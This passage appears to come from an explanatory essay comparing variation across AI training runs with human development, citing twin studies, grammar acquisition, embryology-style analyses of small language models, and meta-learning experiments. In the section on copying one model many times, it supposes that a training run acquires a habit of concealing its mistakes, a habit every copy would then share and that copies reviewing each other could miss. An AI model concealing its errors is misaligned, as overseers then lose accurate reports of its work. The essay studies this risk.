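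The variation that neither genes nor shared upbringing explains is the most relevant to training runs. It includes the effects of different friends and teachers, developmental noise and measurement error. With a correlation of 0.42, the typical gap between identical twins is about 76 percent (√(1 − 0.42)) of the gap between two strangers. If a tenth to a fifth of the variation is measurement error, the true gap is smaller but still large. Two training runs that differed this much in their political or moral preferences would not count as having converged.

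However, Fuentes and Bird (2022) argue in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure* that heritability doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture. It also leaves out whatever everyone has in common. Genes give almost everybody two legs, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents and disease, so the heritability of leg number is low. Twin studies of values could likewise miss a large inherited core that nearly all people share.

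Surveys of many countries offer some evidence that people share a core of values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in dozens of countries ranked the ten basic values that Huang and colleagues later used to test language models. Benevolence was usually near the top of a country's average ranking and power near the bottom. Individuals vary more than these averages show. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that, for most values, people within a country differ from one another much more than countries do. Rigoli, who has proposed a computational theory of people's ultimate values, describes "dramatic variability" in the ones that different people pursue.

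People's values are very similar compared with the full range of goals that a machine could have. Hardly anyone, for example, grows up caring only about green mats. But people still differ a lot when the standard is what two of them need to agree on to vote the same way or raise a child together.

### Whether children learn the same grammar

Language is the usual example of people converging despite different experiences. No two children hear the same sentences, yet children in one community grow up to understand one another and largely agree on which sentences are grammatical. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with many grammars, so children must inherit something that rules out most of those grammars.

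His best-known example is the choice between the linear and hierarchical rules for forming questions, where small language models trained with different seeds learned different rules. In 1987, Crain and Nakayama tested children aged three to five by having them ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. One prompt was "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made various mistakes, but none asked "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which the linear rule would produce.

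Some critics reply that children's input is richer than Chomsky supposed. The language model results give this some support, because training on the right kind of ordinary statement was enough to make every seed favour the hierarchical rule. But children may not use the same data in the same way, and even small models are typically trained on far more examples of a construction than a young child hears.

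Others doubt that people converge as closely as the argument assumes. In 2010, Street and Dąbrowska tested adult native speakers of English on passive sentences and on words such as "every". Highly educated speakers made almost no mistakes, while some less educated speakers did noticeably worse but improved after brief practice. People can talk for years without noticing that their grammars differ, because context usually makes the meaning clear.

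A study of Korean comes closest to the experiments with repeated training runs. Korean verbs come at the end of the clause, so ordinary sentences seldom reveal where the verb belongs in the underlying structure. Han, Musolino and Lidz reported in 2016 that Korean speakers disagree about the meaning of certain sentences that combine a negative with a word like "every", and that these disagreements reveal two different grammars. Each speaker was consistent, but parents' grammars didn't predict their children's, which suggests that something within each child, possibly chance, determined which grammar the child learned. When the language they heard didn't determine the grammar, children behaved much as models do when their training data fit two rules equally well.

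### Inherited plans and random starts

Animals begin development with a plan that evolution produced, while most networks start with random weights. This should make networks less consistent than animals, but the two starting points are more alike than they seem. Byrnes compares the cortex to an untrained image network, whose weights are random but whose designers have already decided which layers connect and built in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. He thinks genes similarly determine the large-scale wiring of the cortex and leave the detail to learning.

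In post-training, the contrast nearly disappears. Every assistant built on one base model inherits billions of trained weights, a far more detailed inheritance than a genome gives a brain. That may be why instruction data changed a model's cognitive biases less than the choice of base model did. But these weights usually come from a single pretraining run. A species' genome has passed through a huge number of individuals, and genetic variants that produced badly behaved offspring would often have disappeared. If a base model has an unusual trait because of its random seed, every assistant built on it starts with that trait.

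Reinforcement learning adds something like inborn reward circuitry. Developers can give every run exactly the same reward, whereas people inherit slightly different reward circuitry. The rewards differ if each run uses a reward model built on a different base model.

### Selection for the same result

Natural selection can favour development that turns out the same way each time. AI developers mostly choose training recipes for low loss and high test scores, and they rarely repeat a large model's training enough times to see how much the results vary.

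Developers might still make training runs somewhat more consistent without aiming to, because better recipes could reduce the effects of chance. Siegal and Bergman's networks became resistant to mutation because they had to settle into a stable state, although nothing rewarded resistance. Developers similarly discard recipes that make training unstable. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the well-tuned recipe with the best test accuracy was also the one whose accuracy depended least on the size of the initial weights.

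This robustness may not extend to values, however. The gene networks became robust only in the outcome that survival depended on, and their form could drift. Similarly, a recipe chosen for accuracy could reliably produce accurate models while the seed determined how each model behaves in situations the tests don't cover. In post-training, where runs cost less, a developer could train ten assistants with each of several recipes, compare their behaviour, and choose the recipe whose assistants most consistently behave well. Reinforcement learning makes this comparison more expensive and more necessary, because chance affects the experience each run learns from.

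### Correction by others

A child who grabs toys gets a reaction to that behavior from parents, teachers and other children. A pretraining corpus contains plenty of advice about sharing, but the text doesn't change when a model learns the wrong lesson from it.

A simple calculation shows how much responsive correction could matter. Suppose chance events shift a trait each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Without correction, the spread between people grows with the square root of time, reaching a standard deviation of 10 after 100 months. If other people's reactions also remove a tenth of each person's deviation every month, the standard deviation levels off at about 2.3 instead of continuing to grow.

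Some post-training methods weaken this contrast. Training on a fixed set of example answers is no more responsive than pretraining. Reinforcement learning responds to the model's own attempts, so a run that drifts towards rudeness can lose points for it. But it corrects only behavior that the reward model or test can detect and penalize, so two runs with different aims will both go uncorrected as long as both score well.

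People have the same difficulty with one another, since a child can learn to grab toys only when no adult is looking. But people keep meeting others who react to them in new situations. A released model's weights usually stay fixed until its developer trains another version. Users' objections to its answers change the model only if the developer uses them in later training.

### One run copied many times

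Suppose 1 percent of people and 1 percent of training runs acquire a habit of concealing their mistakes. In a city of a million people, about 10,000 have the habit, and their colleagues can notice it one case at a time. If a company trains one model and runs a million copies, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy has the habit and a 1 percent chance that every copy does. The expected number is 10,000 in both cases, but the worst outcome for the model is that all million copies conceal their mistakes.

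Copies of an AI model can share a weakness, as cloned crops do. Most exported bananas come from clones of one variety, the Cavendish, so a fungus that can kill one plant can threaten nearly all of them. Copies are also poor checks on each other. A human auditor might notice what a colleague overlooked, but a copy reviewing another copy's work could have the same blind spot.

Repeating post-training would add some variety, though all the assistants would share whatever they inherited from the base model. Reinforcement learning would add more variety if each run explored separately, but if a company released only its best run, all the released copies would again come from a single run. Instructions and conversation history can make copies act differently without changing what they learned.

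Training each copy in a separate run would also have a drawback, because the company would learn less about the other copies from testing one. Copies from a single run all share its faults, so a tester who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them.

### Stages that recur across seeds

Despite these differences, networks also develop in ways that resemble embryonic development. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four training runs of a small language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The runs differed in initialization and data order.

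The researchers estimated how each head affected the model's prediction of each word fragment in a text. They made small random changes to a head's weights and checked whether the changes that hurt the model's predictions overall also made that fragment less likely. If so, the head was probably helping to predict it. This gave each fragment a list of 16 numbers, one per head. A program then placed fragments with similar lists close together on a flat map.

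The finished maps looked like a long, striped snake, with separate regions for different kinds of text, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases. All four runs produced much the same layout and went through similar stages at nearly the same times. The model first learned common pairs of fragments, then longer patterns. It then developed heads that attend to the previous fragment, and later the induction heads that continue repeated phrases.

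The heads that did these jobs differed between runs:

| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Two runs used a pair of heads for each job, while the other two used a single head. This difference is more informative than which numbered heads each run used, since the numbering is arbitrary. An animal's body plan can similarly stay constant while its detailed wiring varies.

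One feature of the maps looks like equifinality. All four finished models had a "spacing fin", a group of blank spaces arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them. In seeds 1 and 2, some of these spaces split off from the rest of the map during training, and in seed 1 they later rejoined it. In seeds 3 and 4 they didn't split off, but the fin still formed. Wang and colleagues don't know why the routes differed.

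The runs resemble each other partly because of one broad effect. In the first run, a single dimension accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the lists. It mostly reflected whether the heads as a whole made a fragment more or less likely, so maps could look very similar while differing in finer respects. The researchers also examined the other three runs less closely than the first. The shared structure concerns spaces, word endings and repetition, which every model has to handle to predict text well, whereas training puts less pressure on a preference that seldom affects the next word.

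### Starting weights that carry a bias

Researchers can also give networks something like an inherited plan. In meta-learning, a program trains a network on many related tasks and adjusts its starting weights so that it will learn the next task quickly. The inner step is ordinary training:

new weights = starting weights − step sizes × gradient

The outer program changes the starting weights and step sizes to reduce the error that remains after this step. Over many tasks, this biases the starting weights towards the kinds of solution that have worked before, somewhat as natural selection favours animals that are born ready to learn what they will need.

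In the two-weight network, if past tasks nearly always depended on the first input, meta-learning might start every run with weights near (0.9, 0). Training on the ambiguous data would then add 0.05 to each weight, so every run would end near (0.95, 0.05). The runs would converge because they inherited similar starting weights, even though the data don't determine which input the network should rely on.

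In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) meta-trained 430 models of four common designs. One task was to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from a few labelled examples. With five examples and random starting weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5 to 73.4 percent, depending on the design and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or codes. With meta-learned starting weights, a single step raised it to between 82.3 and 85.8 percent, so the inherited bias made the designs perform both better and more alike.

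A network's starting weights can greatly affect how quickly it learns language. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network that started with meta-learned weights picked up new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same network starting with random weights needed about 20,000. This shows that what Chomsky thought children inherit could be a starting point from which the right rules are easy to learn, rather than an explicit set of rules.

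These experiments compared average performance, so they don't establish that separate runs with meta-learned weights make the same choices on ambiguous data. They do show that an inherited bias can hurt performance when it doesn't suit the task. In one test, networks trained on modular arithmetic with moduli from 1 to 20 had to learn functions with moduli from 21 to 40. One network, given 20 examples of a new function, tried to fit them with curves like those it had been trained on. Errors stayed high even with 100 examples, when the simplest design, working from pictures, had an average squared error of 53.9, compared with 31.1 for the same design after ten steps from random weights.
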